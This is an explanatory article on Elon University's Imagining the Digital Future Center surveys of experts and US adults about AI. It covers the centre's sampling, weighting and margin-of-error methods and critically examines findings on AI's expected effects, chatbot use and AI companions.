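# Elon University's surveys of what experts and the public expect from AI

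## The center and how it runs its surveys

The Imagining the Digital Future Center is a research group at Elon University, a private university in North Carolina. It studies how digital technology may affect people and societies, and since 2023 its surveys have dealt mostly with artificial intelligence. It collects opinions in two ways. In an *expert canvassing*, the center sends a questionnaire to people it has chosen and publishes the answers it receives. In a *public poll*, it hires a polling firm to question a sample of US adults and weight their answers, counting some more than others so that the sample matches the population in age, education and other traits. Both methods produce percentages, but those from a poll estimate what US adults in general think, while those from a canvassing describe only the few hundred people who answered.

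Elon University set up the center in 2000 under the name Imagining the Internet. From 2004 to 2023 it worked with Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling and research organization in Washington, on a series of canvassings about the future of the internet. Janna Anderson, a professor of communications at Elon and the center's founding director, co-wrote those reports from the start. Lee Rainie, who directed Pew's internet and technology research for 24 years, then moved to Elon to lead the center. It relaunched as the Imagining the Digital Future Center on February 29, 2024, with a report on AI. Elon University's announcement, *The Imagining the Digital Future Center*, says the partnership with Pew had produced 48 reports by then. The center's home page also gives 48 reports, and it dates the new name to 2024. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie,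 2026) gives 49 reports and dates the new name to 2023.

Before the relaunch, the series had consisted of expert canvassings. The February 2024 report was the first to pair one with a national public poll.

### The surveys since 2023

| When | Who answered | Sample size | Polling firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 27, 2022–Feb. 21, 2023 | Invited experts | 305 | None (canvassing, with Pew) |
| Oct. 4–Nov. 6, 2023 | Invited experts | 328 | None (canvassing) |
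| Oct. 20–22, 2023 | US adults | 1,021 | Ipsos |
| 2024 | US public, on AI and the election | – | – |
| Dec. 27, 2024–Feb. 1, 2025 | Invited experts | 301 | None (canvassing) |
| Released Jan. 2025 | University leaders | 337 | – |
| Jan. 21–23, 2025 | US adults who use chatbots | 500, from 939 screened | SSRS |
| July 17–20, 2025 | US adults | 1,005 | SSRS |
| Dec. 26, 2025–Feb. 12, 2026 | Invited experts | 386 | None (canvassing) |
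| Released Jan. 2026 | College and university faculty | 1,057 | – |
| May 14–18, 2026 | US adults | 1,505, including 1,163 chatbot users | – |
| May 18–22, 2026 | US adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes | 1,000, from 4,031 screened | YouGov |
| Published Oct. 13, 2026 | US adults, on AI and work | – | – |

*A dash marks a detail not confirmed.*

The center ran the surveys of university leaders and faculty with the American Association of Colleges and Universities. The first canvassing on the list asked about digital change in general, including AI. Two of the 2026 polls ran in May, the second starting on the day the first ended. They had related subjects and are easy to mix up, but they surveyed different populations.

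### An expert canvassing, step by step

The center begins with a list of names, many of them from its earlier studies. Some go back to a 2003 project that identified people who had made predictions about the internet between 1990 and 1995. The center then adds officials, technologists, professors, graduate students, think-tank staff and activists. It also looks for people connected with organizations such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, and the AI experts panel of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

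The list of invited experts changes quickly. Rainie and Anderson (2024), in *A New Age of Enlightenment*, put the 2023 list at 2,000 people, more than 1,000 of them added that fall. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* reports a list of more than 2,000 for the next canvassing, with more than 1,000 added in the last four months of 2024. If these figures are right, roughly half of the people invited the second time were new to the database. If the experts' percentages change between the two canvassings, the first explanation to rule out is that different people were invited.

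The invitation includes a link to an online form, and the center encourages invitees to share the link with anyone they think would be interested. The center acknowledges that this may have caused a small "snowball" effect but does not estimate its size.

In 2023 respondents answered a long series of multiple-choice questions before reaching the essay question, which asked how life will have changed by 2040. Of the 328 who answered anything, 251 did the multiple-choice part and 166 wrote an essay. The 2025 form had three multiple-choice questions, one of them a grid of twelve human traits, and then asked for 500 to 1,000 words in the style of a newspaper opinion column. Between 250 and 260 people answered each multiple-choice question, and 191 wrote an essay. The last canvassing with Pew began with an essay on the best changes to come and another on the most harmful ones, and ended with one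 multiple-choice question about the respondent's mood. The order matters to anyone reading the essays as spontaneous testimony, because people who have just rated AI's likely effect on empathy, curiosity and mental well-being start writing with those words in mind.

Respondents choose whether to sign their answers. Those who stay anonymous can describe their background, which the center includes in the report. The center edits some answers lightly for style and states that people speak for themselves, not their employers. Some people sign answers in more than one survey. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers and a vice president at Google, signed answers in 2023 and 2025.

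By 2026 the center was asking its experts whether they had written their essays with help from *large language models* (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Of the 197 essay writers who answered, 74% reported no help from an LLM, 19% some help, and 7% help that made a significant difference. Anderson and Rainie also used LLMs to help find broad themes in the answers and to organize the report, but not to write it. The report's list of themes therefore rests partly on a model's sorting of the essays, which is a reason to check the essays themselves for anything important.

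The center calls all of this "nonscientific", meaning that nobody drew the respondents at random from a known population. The plainest warning is in Pew Research Center's *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes* (2023), which describes its results as "not projectable to any population other than the individuals" who gave them. The results can therefore support a claim about "half of the experts who replied", but not about "half of experts".

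### Who replies

Response rates give a rough idea of how selective the process is. In 2022–23 the center and Pew emailed more than 10,000 people and heard from 305, about 3%. In 2023 the center wrote to about 2,000 and heard from 328, or 16%. The 2025 canvassing brought 301 replies from more than 2,000 invitations, at most 15%, and the one for 2026 brought 386 from more than 4,000, just under 10%. The number of replies stayed between 300 and 400 while the number of invitations varied fivefold. The 2022–23 list also included "members of the interested public", whom the center doesn't mention in describing its later lists. This may partly explain the low response rate that year.

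These rates are rough, and the errors mostly make them too high. People who got the link from a colleague are counted among the replies but not the invitations, so the true rate among the people invited is lower. Treating "more than 4,000" invitations as exactly 4,000 also overstates the rate. Dead email addresses would make it too low, because they count as invitations that nobody received. The center also counts anyone who answered at least one question. If only written answers count, the 2023 rate falls to about 8% and the 2026 rate to about 6%.

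The low response rate matters because there is no reason to expect the people who replied to be just like those who didn't. The form asks busy people for an unpaid essay on what AI will do to humanity, and those with something urgent to say have the most reason to write one. A polling firm can correct some of this bias in a sample of the public because the census shows what the public looks like, but there is no equivalent for experts.

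Rainie and Anderson report that, of the 2023 respondents who named a primary area of interest, 33% were professors or teachers, 17% research scientists, 14% futurists or consultants, 9% technology developers or administrators, 8% advocates or activist users, 4% pioneers of the internet, and 3% entrepreneurs or business leaders. The rest chose "other". The mix in the last canvassing with Pew was similar, with 37% professors or teachers and 6.5% developers or administrators. Elon University's headline called the 2023 group "technology experts", which is defensible but could wrongly suggest engineers at AI companies. Professors and teachers outnumbered developers and administrators by more than three to one. Of the 216 people who gave a location, 62% were in North America and 20% in Europe.

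### A public poll, step by step

Polling firms usually keep a panel, a standing group of people who have agreed to take surveys, and draw a new sample from it for each poll. The conclusions a poll can support depend first on how people joined the panel.

For a *probability-based panel*, the firm invites people by picking addresses or phone numbers at random, and nobody can join without an invitation. The center's first public poll, in October 2023, used such a panel, the KnowledgePanel run by the research company Ipsos. Ipsos gives a laptop and an internet connection to people who agree to join but have no internet access. This matters for a survey about AI because a panel of people who were already online would leave out some of those least likely to use the technology.

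In 2025 the center used another firm, SSRS, whose panel works on the same principle. SSRS recruits most members by randomly drawing home addresses from the US Postal Service's delivery file, and adds some through random calls to prepaid cell phones. Members who don't use the internet, or don't like taking surveys online, can answer a live interviewer by phone.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center published a detailed account of how SSRS ran the July 2025 poll. The poll was an omnibus, a regular survey for which SSRS draws a new sample from its panel twice a month. SSRS sent a small batch of invitations on July 17 to check that the questionnaire worked, then sent the rest. Panel members who didn't respond got up to three reminder emails, and up to three text messages if they had agreed to receive them. Those who finished online got an electronic gift card, and SSRS gave larger ones to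 people who had not completed high school to encourage more of them to take part. By July 20 it had 1,005 interviews, 975 online and 30 by phone, all in English. The January poll had also offered Spanish, which 27 of its 500 respondents used. The July poll therefore excluded adults who could answer only in Spanish, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

When a poll needs only part of the public, the polling firm *screens* people by asking everyone an opening question and continuing only with those who qualify. In January 2025, SSRS asked 939 panel members whether they ever use LLMs, naming several as examples. The 500 who did went on to the full questionnaire. The results, published in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind*, therefore include percentages of two different groups. The share of adults who use LLMs is based on all 939 people, while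 nearly every other figure describes users only. The center warns of this in its *topline*, the published list of a survey's exact questions with the percentage giving each answer. Those figures need the words "of users" to be quoted accurately. To fit in more questions, SSRS also split the users into groups of 261 and 239 and asked some questions of only one group.

Weighting comes last. In the July poll each person started with a base weight,

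$$BW = W \times \frac{N_h}{n_h}$$

where $W$ is the weight the person already carries as a panel member, $N_h$ is the size of the group (the stratum, $h$) from which SSRS drew that person, and $n_h$ is the number it drew. If a stratum has 2,000 members and SSRS draws 100, each of them stands for 20 before any further correction. Then comes *raking*. The firm adjusts the weights until the sample has the right mix of, say, sex and age, then does the same for age and education, which slightly upsets the first adjustment, and goes round again until everything fits at once. SSRS raked on sex, age, education, race and ethnicity, region, home ownership, household size, population density, civic engagement, voter status, religion, party and frequency of internet use. The last of these probably does a good deal of work in a survey on AI. Without it, a sample that was online too much would also know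 chatbots too well.

### The matched sample of May 2026

For its poll on AI companions, the center used YouGov, which has a different kind of panel, an *opt-in panel* of people who volunteered to take surveys. Their chance of being selected is unknown, so YouGov has to use statistical methods afterwards to make the sample resemble the population.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) describes how YouGov conducted the survey. Jason Husser directs the Elon University Poll, a separate unit of the university, and three members of the *Washington Post*'s editorial staff helped create the questionnaire. Between May 18 and 22, YouGov interviewed 4,268 adults who use the internet. It built a model population from the American Community Survey, a very large government survey, and matched respondents to that population on gender, age, race and education, which left 4,031. It then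 estimated how closely each respondent resembled members of the model population, adding region and home ownership to the comparison, and set weights accordingly. Finally, it adjusted the sample to match the 2024 presidential vote and detailed combinations of gender, age, race and education. The sample included the 1,000 people who use AI for emotional or social purposes, and only they answered the whole questionnaire.

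Matching of this kind works to the extent that the traits in the model explain the answers. If people who volunteer for online surveys are more inclined to chat with a bot when they feel low than others of the same age, race, schooling and vote, the poll will overstate companion use, and none of these adjustments will reveal it. The problem is milder in probability-based panels, where people can still refuse to join but the firm randomly chooses whom to ask. The YouGov sample also leaves out adults who are not online. Rainie and Husser say so in their methods, and that narrower description is better to quote than one of their headings, which reads "all U.S. adults".

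It therefore helps to know which kind of panel produced a figure from the center, especially before calling a difference between two years a trend. The same applies to the center's other public polls of 2026. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes the May 14–18 poll as "nationally representative", a phrase that firms use for both kinds of panel. That poll also includes an oversample, a deliberate surplus of interviews with some group, which the weights have to scale back. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), which covers the poll on jobs, has a separate methodology document, which is the place to check that poll's panel type.

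### Working out the margin of error

The *margin of error* is the range around a poll figure that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. It covers nothing else: a loaded question or a missing group leaves it untouched. At the usual 95% level of confidence the formula is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{D \times \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of people, $p$ is the share giving an answer, and $D$ is the *design effect*, the factor by which weighting increases a sample's statistical variance. Weighting has this cost because a sample in which some people count double and others count half contains less information than its size suggests. Pollsters print the margin for $p = 0.5$, where it is widest.

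With no design effect, the margin of error for the 500 LLM users surveyed in January 2025 would be ±4.4 percentage points. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reports a design effect of 1.37, which raises the margin to the published ±5.1 and makes the 500 weighted interviews about as precise as 365 unweighted ones. The formula also matches the published margins for the two half-samples, giving ±7.0 for 261 people with a design effect of 1.33 and ±7.5 for 239 people with a design effect of 1.40. These margins are wide. If 50% of the smaller group say yes to a question, the range for all LLM users is about 42% to 58%.

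The margin for all 939 people screened doesn't fit the pattern. The center prints ±3.2, which is what the formula gives with $D = 1$, meaning no design effect. But SSRS weighted those 939 as well, so there must have been one. If it was also about 1.37, the margin should be ±3.7. A half-point difference will rarely change a conclusion, but this margin applies to the share of adults who use LLMs, the most widely quoted number in the survey.

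The same formula also gives the other polls' design effects from their sample sizes and margins of error. For Ipsos in October 2023, 1,021 people and a margin of ±3.2 points imply a design effect of about 1.1. For SSRS in July 2025, 1,005 people and ±3.5 points imply about 1.3. YouGov's 1,000 people and ±3.68 points imply about 1.4, so its sample needed somewhat more correction by weighting. YouGov's margin is less certain than its two decimals suggest, because the formula assumes random selection. For an opt-in panel, it holds only if matching and weighting have made the volunteers behave like a random sample.

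The difference between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone, because both are subject to sampling error. If each poll has a margin of ±3.5 points, a change between them has to reach about 5 points before chance stops being a good explanation. The canvassings have no margin of error because they don't use random samples.

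## What experts and the public expect from AI

### Life in 2040

In the fall of 2023 the center asked its experts and the US public how AI would affect a list of topics by 2040. For each topic, people could answer that the impact would be more positive than negative, more negative than positive, an equal mix of the two, or little or nothing. Fifteen topics appeared on both groups' lists. The experts leaned positive on seven of them, including healthcare, schools and the environment. The public leaned positive only on healthcare and on day-to-day work tasks, where 31% expected a more positive impact and 29% a more negative one.

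On some topics, a smaller share of the public than of the experts expected harm, even though the result above makes the public seem more pessimistic. The table below uses the topline results Rainie and Anderson published for both groups and combines the "somewhat more negative" and "far more negative" answers.

| Impact of AI by 2040 on | Experts, negative | Public, negative | Public, negative, without "not sure" and refusals |
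|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 79% | 66% | 80% |
| Politics and elections | 67% | 51% | 69% |
| Job opportunities | 43% | 55% | 69% |
| Reducing wealth inequality | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| Day-to-day work tasks | 7% | 29% | 36% |

*The last column is a recalculation from the published figures.*

Going by the first two columns, experts worried more than the public about privacy and politics, and less about jobs. Much of this difference comes from the answer options. The public could choose "not sure", and 17% did so on privacy, 18% on jobs and 24% on politics. Another 1% or 2% refused to answer. The experts' published table has no "not sure" column, so experts without a view apparently had to pick another answer or skip the item, and those who skipped it are not counted in the percentages.

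The last column recalculates the public's percentages without "not sure" answers and refusals, so that they can be compared with the experts'. On privacy, the remaining answers total 82%, so the public's 66% becomes about 80%, and the gap with the experts shrinks from 13 points to about one. On politics, a 16-point gap becomes a 2-point gap in the other direction. Both remaining differences are well inside the poll's margin of error. On jobs, the gap grows from 12 points to 26. Leaving out the unsure can only raise the public's percentages, so it closes gaps where the experts looked more pessimistic and widens them where the public did.

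For a statement about US adults, 66% is the right figure on privacy because it is a share of all respondents, including those who weren't sure. The recalculated figure of 80% is fairer for a comparison with the experts, but it describes only the adults who had a view and doesn't show whether the unsure would have leaned a different way if pressed.

Some disagreements remain after the recalculation. On wealth inequality, the public is still 16 points below the experts. The item asked about AI's impact on "reducing wealth inequalities", so a negative answer means that AI would get in the way of reducing them. This confusing wording may help explain why 30% of the public were not sure. On day-to-day work tasks, 72% of the experts expected a mostly positive impact, compared with 38% of the adults who had a view. The experts were confident that AI would improve the working day but much less confident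 about how many people would have jobs.

Two rows of the experts' table must contain errors, because the healthcare percentages add up to 107% and the criminal justice percentages to 128%. The healthcare error doesn't change the main result, since taking all 7 surplus points from the 78% who expected a mostly positive impact would still leave 71%. The criminal justice error is more serious. The row's two negative figures, 25% and 42%, are identical to those for politics in the row above, so someone may have copied them by mistake. If the other four figures are correct, about 39% of the experts expected a mostly negative impact on criminal justice, far below the 67% that the two printed figures add up to.

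### What the experts said about AGI

The 2023 canvassing also asked about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The experts split almost evenly on whether there will be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI has been achieved, with 45% thinking it very or somewhat likely, 49% thinking it unlikely, and 6% unsure. They were also split on whether AGI could pose an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, which 48% thought likely and 46% unlikely. Around 250 people answered each question, so the difference between 48% and 46% is about five people.

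Both questions are easy to misquote. The first is about what scientists will agree on, and they could go on arguing for years after a system that many of them would call AGI. Someone who expected AGI in 2035 and a long dispute about it could reasonably have answered "unlikely". The second is about how likely it is that AGI "could pose" a risk "at some point in the future, probably beyond 2040". A person who puts the chance of human extinction at 2% might still answer "very likely", because a 2% chance is a risk. So the 48% doesn't measure the chance of extinction or the share of people who expect it.

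The experts' feelings were less evenly divided than their predictions. When asked about the advances toward AGI they expected by 2040, 37% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 39% felt both equally.

The public poll didn't include the AGI questions. Its closest question was whether people can design AI programs that consistently make decisions in people's best interest in complex situations. In response, 31% said this was possible, 31% said it wasn't, and 38% were not sure.

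### Being human in 2035

In 2025 the center shifted its focus from institutions to people. In a canvassing that ended in February, it asked experts whether living with advanced AI would change 12 human capacities for better or worse by 2035. It asked the public the same question, in the same words, in a July poll. The experts leaned negative on nine capacities and positive on curiosity, decision-making and creativity, while the public leaned negative on all 12.

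The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025) says that "most of these experts" predicted mostly negative change in nine human traits and abilities. The experts leaned negative on these nine, but none of the negative shares is above 50%. The share is exactly 50% for social and emotional intelligence and for the willingness to think deeply about complex concepts, and it ranges from 36% to 48% for the other seven.

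For decision-making and problem-solving, 40% of the experts expected mostly positive change and 30% mostly negative. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* reports figures of 16% and 48% for the public. Both groups leaned negative on metacognition, the ability to think analytically about one's own thinking, but by a much smaller margin among the experts (36% to 27%) than among the public (53% to 10%). For trust in shared values and cultural norms, 48% of the experts expected mostly negative change, compared with 41% of the public.

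Here too the public could answer "I don't know", and between 10% and 15% did so on each capacity. The experts' published shares add up to 1 to 7 points less than 100%, presumably because some experts were also unsure. Excluding the "I don't know" and missing answers narrows the gap between the two groups on trust from 7 points to about 4, but widens it on metacognition from 17 points to about 24 and on decision-making from 18 to about 23. The experts' greater hope for people's thinking skills is therefore a more robust finding than their greater worry about trust.

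Both groups also gave an overall verdict on how AI will change "the essence of being human":

| Change by 2035 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly for the better for most people | 16% | 9% |
| Mostly for the worse for most people | 23% | 25% |
| Better and worse in fairly equal measure | 50% | 41% |
| Little or no change | 6% | 5% |
| Don't know | 5% | 20% |

Only 25% of the public expected change mostly for the worse overall, even though more people expected harm than benefit to every capacity on the list. This may be because the public answered the overall question first, before seeing the list, and its "equal measure" option was an easy choice. Only 16% to 26% chose a similar option in the questions on single capacities. The 25% figure makes the public look much calmer than the 55% who expected a negative effect on social and emotional intelligence, so although both figures are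 correct, neither is much use without the question that produced it.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) points out that AI and the news about it changed quickly in the six months between the surveys of experts and the public, which might account for some of the differences between the two groups. It also reports that adults with more formal education were more likely to expect harm, and calls this striking because educated people are usually more hopeful about new technology. This finding makes the gap between the two groups harder to explain, because the experts included many professors but were more hopeful than the public about decision-making and creativity.

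### The 2024 election

In April 2024 the center and the Elon University Poll questioned 1,020 adults about that year's presidential election, again through Ipsos's probability-based panel and with a margin of ±3.2 points. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *More than three-fourths of Americans fear abuses of artificial intelligence* (2024) leads with the finding that 78% expected AI abuses to affect the outcome. That number isn't in the topline, the Elon University Poll's *AI and elections, politics and democracy* (2024), which lists three kinds of abuse separately. Some 73% thought it very or somewhat likely that manipulation of social media would affect the outcome, 70% said so of fake information, video or audio, and 62% of AI used to talk some voters out of voting. The 78% is probably the share who chose "likely" for at least one of the three. Earlier in the questionnaire, before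 reading about these abuses, respondents answered a more general question about whether AI would help or hurt the election process. Some 39% said hurt, 5% said help, 17% expected not much effect and 37% were not sure. A list of specific dangers evidently gives people something to agree with, and the share who were unsure fell to between 16% and 18%. While 42% were at least somewhat confident that they could spot a faked photo, only 16% thought most voters could.

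### College leaders and faculty

The two surveys with the American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) produced the sharpest disagreement in the series. *Higher Education Leaders Navigate AI Disruption* (2025) reports that late in 2024, 67% of 337 presidents, provosts, deans and other leaders expected generative AI to improve learning outcomes at their schools within five years. *The AI Challenge* (Watson and Rainie, 2026) reports that a year later only 27% of 1,057 faculty members expected this, and 62% expected outcomes to get worse. Leaders expected the effect on students' lives overall to be positive rather than negative by 50% to 12%, while faculty expected it to be negative by 54% to 19%. Nearly all leaders (92%) and faculty (95%) expected students to rely too much on AI, but about three-quarters of faculty expected "a lot" of this, compared with 44% of leaders. Rainie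 told the campus outlet Elon News Network (2026) that the contrast was striking and described faculty as the people on the front line. That is a plausible explanation, since 73% of the faculty had dealt with integrity cases involving AI in their own courses. But AI progress and use continued in the year between the surveys, so some leaders might also have become gloomier by late 2025. Neither sample was random, since both drew on people known to AAC&U, and the reports warn that the results don't generalize to all leaders or all faculty.

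### The 2026 experts on resilience

In a canvassing that ended in February 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts how well people will cope as AI takes on more. Its *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* reports that 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within 10 years, and 56% expected it to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activity and decisions in the time frame they had chosen. Those three verbs cover everything from recommending a restaurant to denying parole, so the 56% can't be read as the share who expect AI to control most decisions. The experts were divided on resilience, with 53% saying most people would be very or somewhat resilient and 45% saying a little or not at all. Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026) adds that the "vast majority"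 called for leaders to build a coordinated resilience infrastructure. None of the published multiple-choice questions covered this, so the claim must rest on the experts' essays. Those essays responded to a prompt about what actions "we" must take right now, and most people who answer such a prompt will call for action. The center also asked what share of people would master each of eight kinds of resilience, such as emotional steadiness and career adaptability, but left the answers out of its report because the essays didn't address those categories.

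### Work and purpose in the 2026 polls

The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked the public about similar worries in its later polls of 2026. In its poll on work, published in October, 83% of US adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Majorities also expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle (68%) and most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling (62%). In addition, 65% agreed that people would lose purpose and dignity if AI took some of the meaning out of their work, though someone could agree with this without expecting it to happen. Opinion was much more evenly split on whether AI would make it easier or harder for workers to flourish five years from now, with 26% saying easier and 34% harder.

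The 83% is well above what Pew Research Center (2026) found in June, when 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expected more. Pew also offered "will not make much difference" and "not sure", which 24% chose in total. The center's higher number may not show greater pessimism if its respondents weren't offered similar options. Pew's own trend is safer to use. It asked the question with the same answer options in August 2024, when 64% expected fewer jobs, so the 7-point rise doesn't come from a change in the options. The 55% who expected a negative impact on job opportunities in the center's 2023 poll can't be used as a baseline for the 83%, because that question was about 2040 and offered a middle answer as well as "little or no impact" and "not sure".

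Rainie and Anderson report that in a May 2026 poll, 64% of US adults agreed that AI, by replacing people in most tasks, "will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life". The other 36% preferred the opposite statement, that AI will free people from most routine tasks and so help them find greater purpose and meaning. A year earlier, 42% had expected mostly negative change in "self-identity, meaning, and purpose in life" by 2035. The 22-point difference isn't a reliable measure of growing pessimism about purpose, because the two polls asked different questions.

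The 2025 and 2026 results can't be compared directly because the questions offered different answers. In 2026, people chose between two statements, and the shares add up to 100%. Both statements assumed that AI will take over most tasks, or most routine ones, so people who doubted that had no answer that matched their view. In 2025, there were five answers: 42% expected mostly negative change, 9% mostly positive, 25% an equal mix and 10% little or none, while 13% didn't know. To compare the years, one has to guess how the 48% who took neither side would have answered with only two choices. If 46% of them had chosen the negative statement, the 2025 result would have been 64%, the same as in 2026. If they had split in the same proportions as the people who did take sides, it would have been 82%, and the 2026 figure would be a large fall.

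In a milder question on nearly the same subject, the May 2026 poll also asked how confident people were that others will keep their sense of motivation and purpose as AI advances. Of the respondents, 46% were not confident, 15% were confident, and 39% gave neither answer. Pessimists still outnumbered optimists by about three to one, but they were not a majority on this question, even though the 64% came from the same respondents.

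## How many Americans use AI, and for what

### The 52% of January 2025

In the center's January 2025 poll, 52% of US adults said they "ever use" LLMs: 17% at least once a day, 10% several times a week, and 25% "less often". Nearly half of users were therefore in the "less often" group, which could mean once a week or twice a year.

"Ever use" refers to a present habit, so someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and then stopped could honestly answer no. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) wrote that half of adults "have used" LLMs, which also includes people who have stopped. The center suspected that the number of users was higher, because email programs, social media and other apps now contain LLMs that people may use without knowing it.

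LLM use varied more with employment than with income or education. Some 62% of full-time workers used LLMs, compared with 55% of part-time workers and 41% of people without a job. Men and women were equally likely to use them.

### What users said in 2025

The rest of the January survey covers only the 500 users. Asked for their main purpose, 51% chose personal, informal learning and planning, 24% work, 11% school, and 9% social encounters such as casual conversation and companionship. But 52% said in a separate question that they used LLMs for work at least sometimes. The 24% is low partly because many users have no job. Among workers, 32% gave work as their main purpose and 46% a personal one, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center. Only 4% of users paid for a subscription themselves, and another 16% had one that somebody else paid for.

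The reported use of specialized language models looks too high. Early in the questionnaire, 42% of users said they used these models for computer programming. But when SSRS later asked half of the users about particular tasks, only 23% of that half said they used any LLM to write or check code. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps people weren't sure what a specialized model was and answered yes anyway. The center's finding that 80% of users had tried specialized models for research may be too high for the same reason.

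SSRS asked only half of the users about harms, and only half about specific developments in the next decade. The table shows how much this reduces precision.

| Answer | Share of users | Number asked | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose is personal learning and planning | 51% | 500 | 46–56% |
| Main purpose is work | 24% | 500 | 20–28% |
| The LLMs they use are smarter than they are | 49% | 500 | 44–54% |
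| Have felt lazy or taken too easy a shortcut | 50% | 239 | 42–58% |
| Have felt they were becoming too dependent | 33% | 261 | 26–40% |
| Have made a significant mistake or bad decision | 23% | 261 | 17–29% |
| LLMs likely to surpass human intelligence in the most important ways | 53% | 261 | 46–60% |
| LLMs likely to cause a significant net loss of jobs | 59% | 261 | 52–66% |
| LLMs likely to cause social isolation | 63% | 239 | 56–70% |

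*The ranges are calculations from the sample sizes and design effects in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's topline.*

Of the respondents, 49% thought the models were smarter than themselves, including 26% who thought them a lot smarter. Another 18% thought the models were about as smart as themselves, and 20% thought them less smart. The question didn't define "smart", so someone thinking of general knowledge could easily rate a chatbot above themselves without believing that it reasons better.

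The table counts harms that had ever happened to people, however rarely. Of those asked, 33% had felt too dependent on an LLM, but only 16% had felt this sometimes or a lot of times, and the others said "not very often". In its write-up, the center mistakenly says that 23% made a significant mistake or bad decision "a lot of the time or sometimes". In the topline, only 11% chose those two answers, and the rest of the 23% said "not very often".

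All 500 LLM users were asked how LLMs would affect people's daily lives over the coming decade. Some 28% expected more good than harm, 20% more harm than good, and 32% an equal mix. In a half-sample, 53% thought it likely that models would surpass human intelligence in the most important ways, including 36% who said "somewhat" rather than "very" likely. In the same half-sample, 55% thought it likely that people would control the models. At least 8% must therefore have thought both likely, and the overlap could be much larger. Because only LLM users answered, the survey can't show whether most Americans expected AI to surpass them.

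### From 52% to 65%

Rainie and Anderson report that in May 2026, 65% of US adults said they had used an LLM in the past week, "up from 52% in early 2025". But the 52% was the share who had *ever* used one, so the comparison probably understates growth.

In January 2025, 27% of respondents used LLMs daily or several times a week, and nearly all of them would have used one in any given week. Another 25% used them "less often" and might or might not have. Weekly use was therefore between 27% and 52%, so it grew by 13 to 38 points over the next 16 months. Growth was as low as 13 points only if every occasional user opened a chatbot that week. If half of them did, weekly use was about 40% and growth about 25 points.

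This calculation assumes that the two samples are comparable. Chance alone is unlikely to explain even the smallest possible rise, because the margin of error on the difference is only about 5 points. Differences in how the polling firms recruited people or worded their questions could matter more. Of the 2026 poll's 1,505 respondents, 1,163 were LLM users. That is 77% rather than 65%, but it is not an estimate for US adults. The poll's oversample could explain the difference, or the center may have counted people as users even if they hadn't used an LLM that week.

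Gemini and ChatGPT both seem to account for some of the growth. In January 2025, 72% of users used ChatGPT and 50% used Gemini, or about 37% and 26% of all adults. By May 2026, 43% of adults had used ChatGPT in the past week and 38% had used Gemini. Gemini therefore gained at least 12 points and ChatGPT at least 6. These are minimums because the earlier figures cover any use and the later ones cover only a week. Many people use both, since 41% of adults had used at least two chatbots that week.

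If the questions about habits stayed the same, users also turned to LLMs for more practical matters. The share using them to look up products rose from 57% to 76%, and the share who had received help with a medical condition rose from 37% to 49%. The share using them for entertainment fell from 60% to 52%. The share who thought the models were smarter than themselves rose from 49% to 56%, a change barely larger than chance might produce.

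Reports of harm changed less. The share of users who felt lazy went from 50% to 51%, manipulated from 21% to 22%, and too dependent from 33% to 39%. Each question went to only half the sample in 2025, so all three differences could be due to chance. Millions of new users had also joined the early adopters, so a flat average could hide growing dependence among people who had used LLMs all along.

AI users in 2026 were much more positive about AI's effect on their own thinking than the public was about its effect on other people's. Among users, 42% said AI had improved their critical thinking and 8% said it had worsened it. Among all adults, 55% were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically. The second figure includes non-users, which may explain part of the difference, but people also tend to judge themselves more kindly than others, and neither question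 measured how well anyone thinks.

### Who counts as an AI companion user

For the center's poll on AI companions, also in May 2026, YouGov screened 4,031 internet users in two steps. They first had to use LLMs at least occasionally, and nobody who used AI once a year or less qualified. They then had to have used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes:

- amusing or entertaining themselves
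- sharing thoughts and experiences
- getting advice on personal matters
- having company when lonely
- discussing their feelings or things on their mind
- roleplaying situations they might face
- romantic chat

Rainie and Husser classed the 27% who passed both steps as "AI companion users". Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on the rise of AI companions* (2026) describes the same 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI. The screening rule doesn't support the word "significant", because someone who once asked ChatGPT for a few limericks and never mentioned their feelings would qualify.

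Entertainment was the most common of the seven purposes, chosen by 66% of companion users. Personal advice came next at 38%, then discussing feelings at 32%, while 20% had used AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Among companion users who opened a chatbot only a few times a year, 76% had used it for entertainment and 4% to discuss feelings. The published tables don't include the share who qualified as companion users through entertainment alone. That share could be much lower than 62%, but it can't be higher, because 38% chose personal advice.

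The 27% may also be too low as a count of people who did any of these seven things. It implies that about 18% of online adults used AI for entertainment (66% of 27%), but in the center's other May poll, 52% of LLM users did, or roughly 34% of all adults. The question format may be one reason for the difference. YouGov asked people to select all that applied from a list, and people usually select fewer items that way than they say yes to when asked about each one separately. The 27% therefore probably overstates emotional attachment to AI and may understate casual fun with it.

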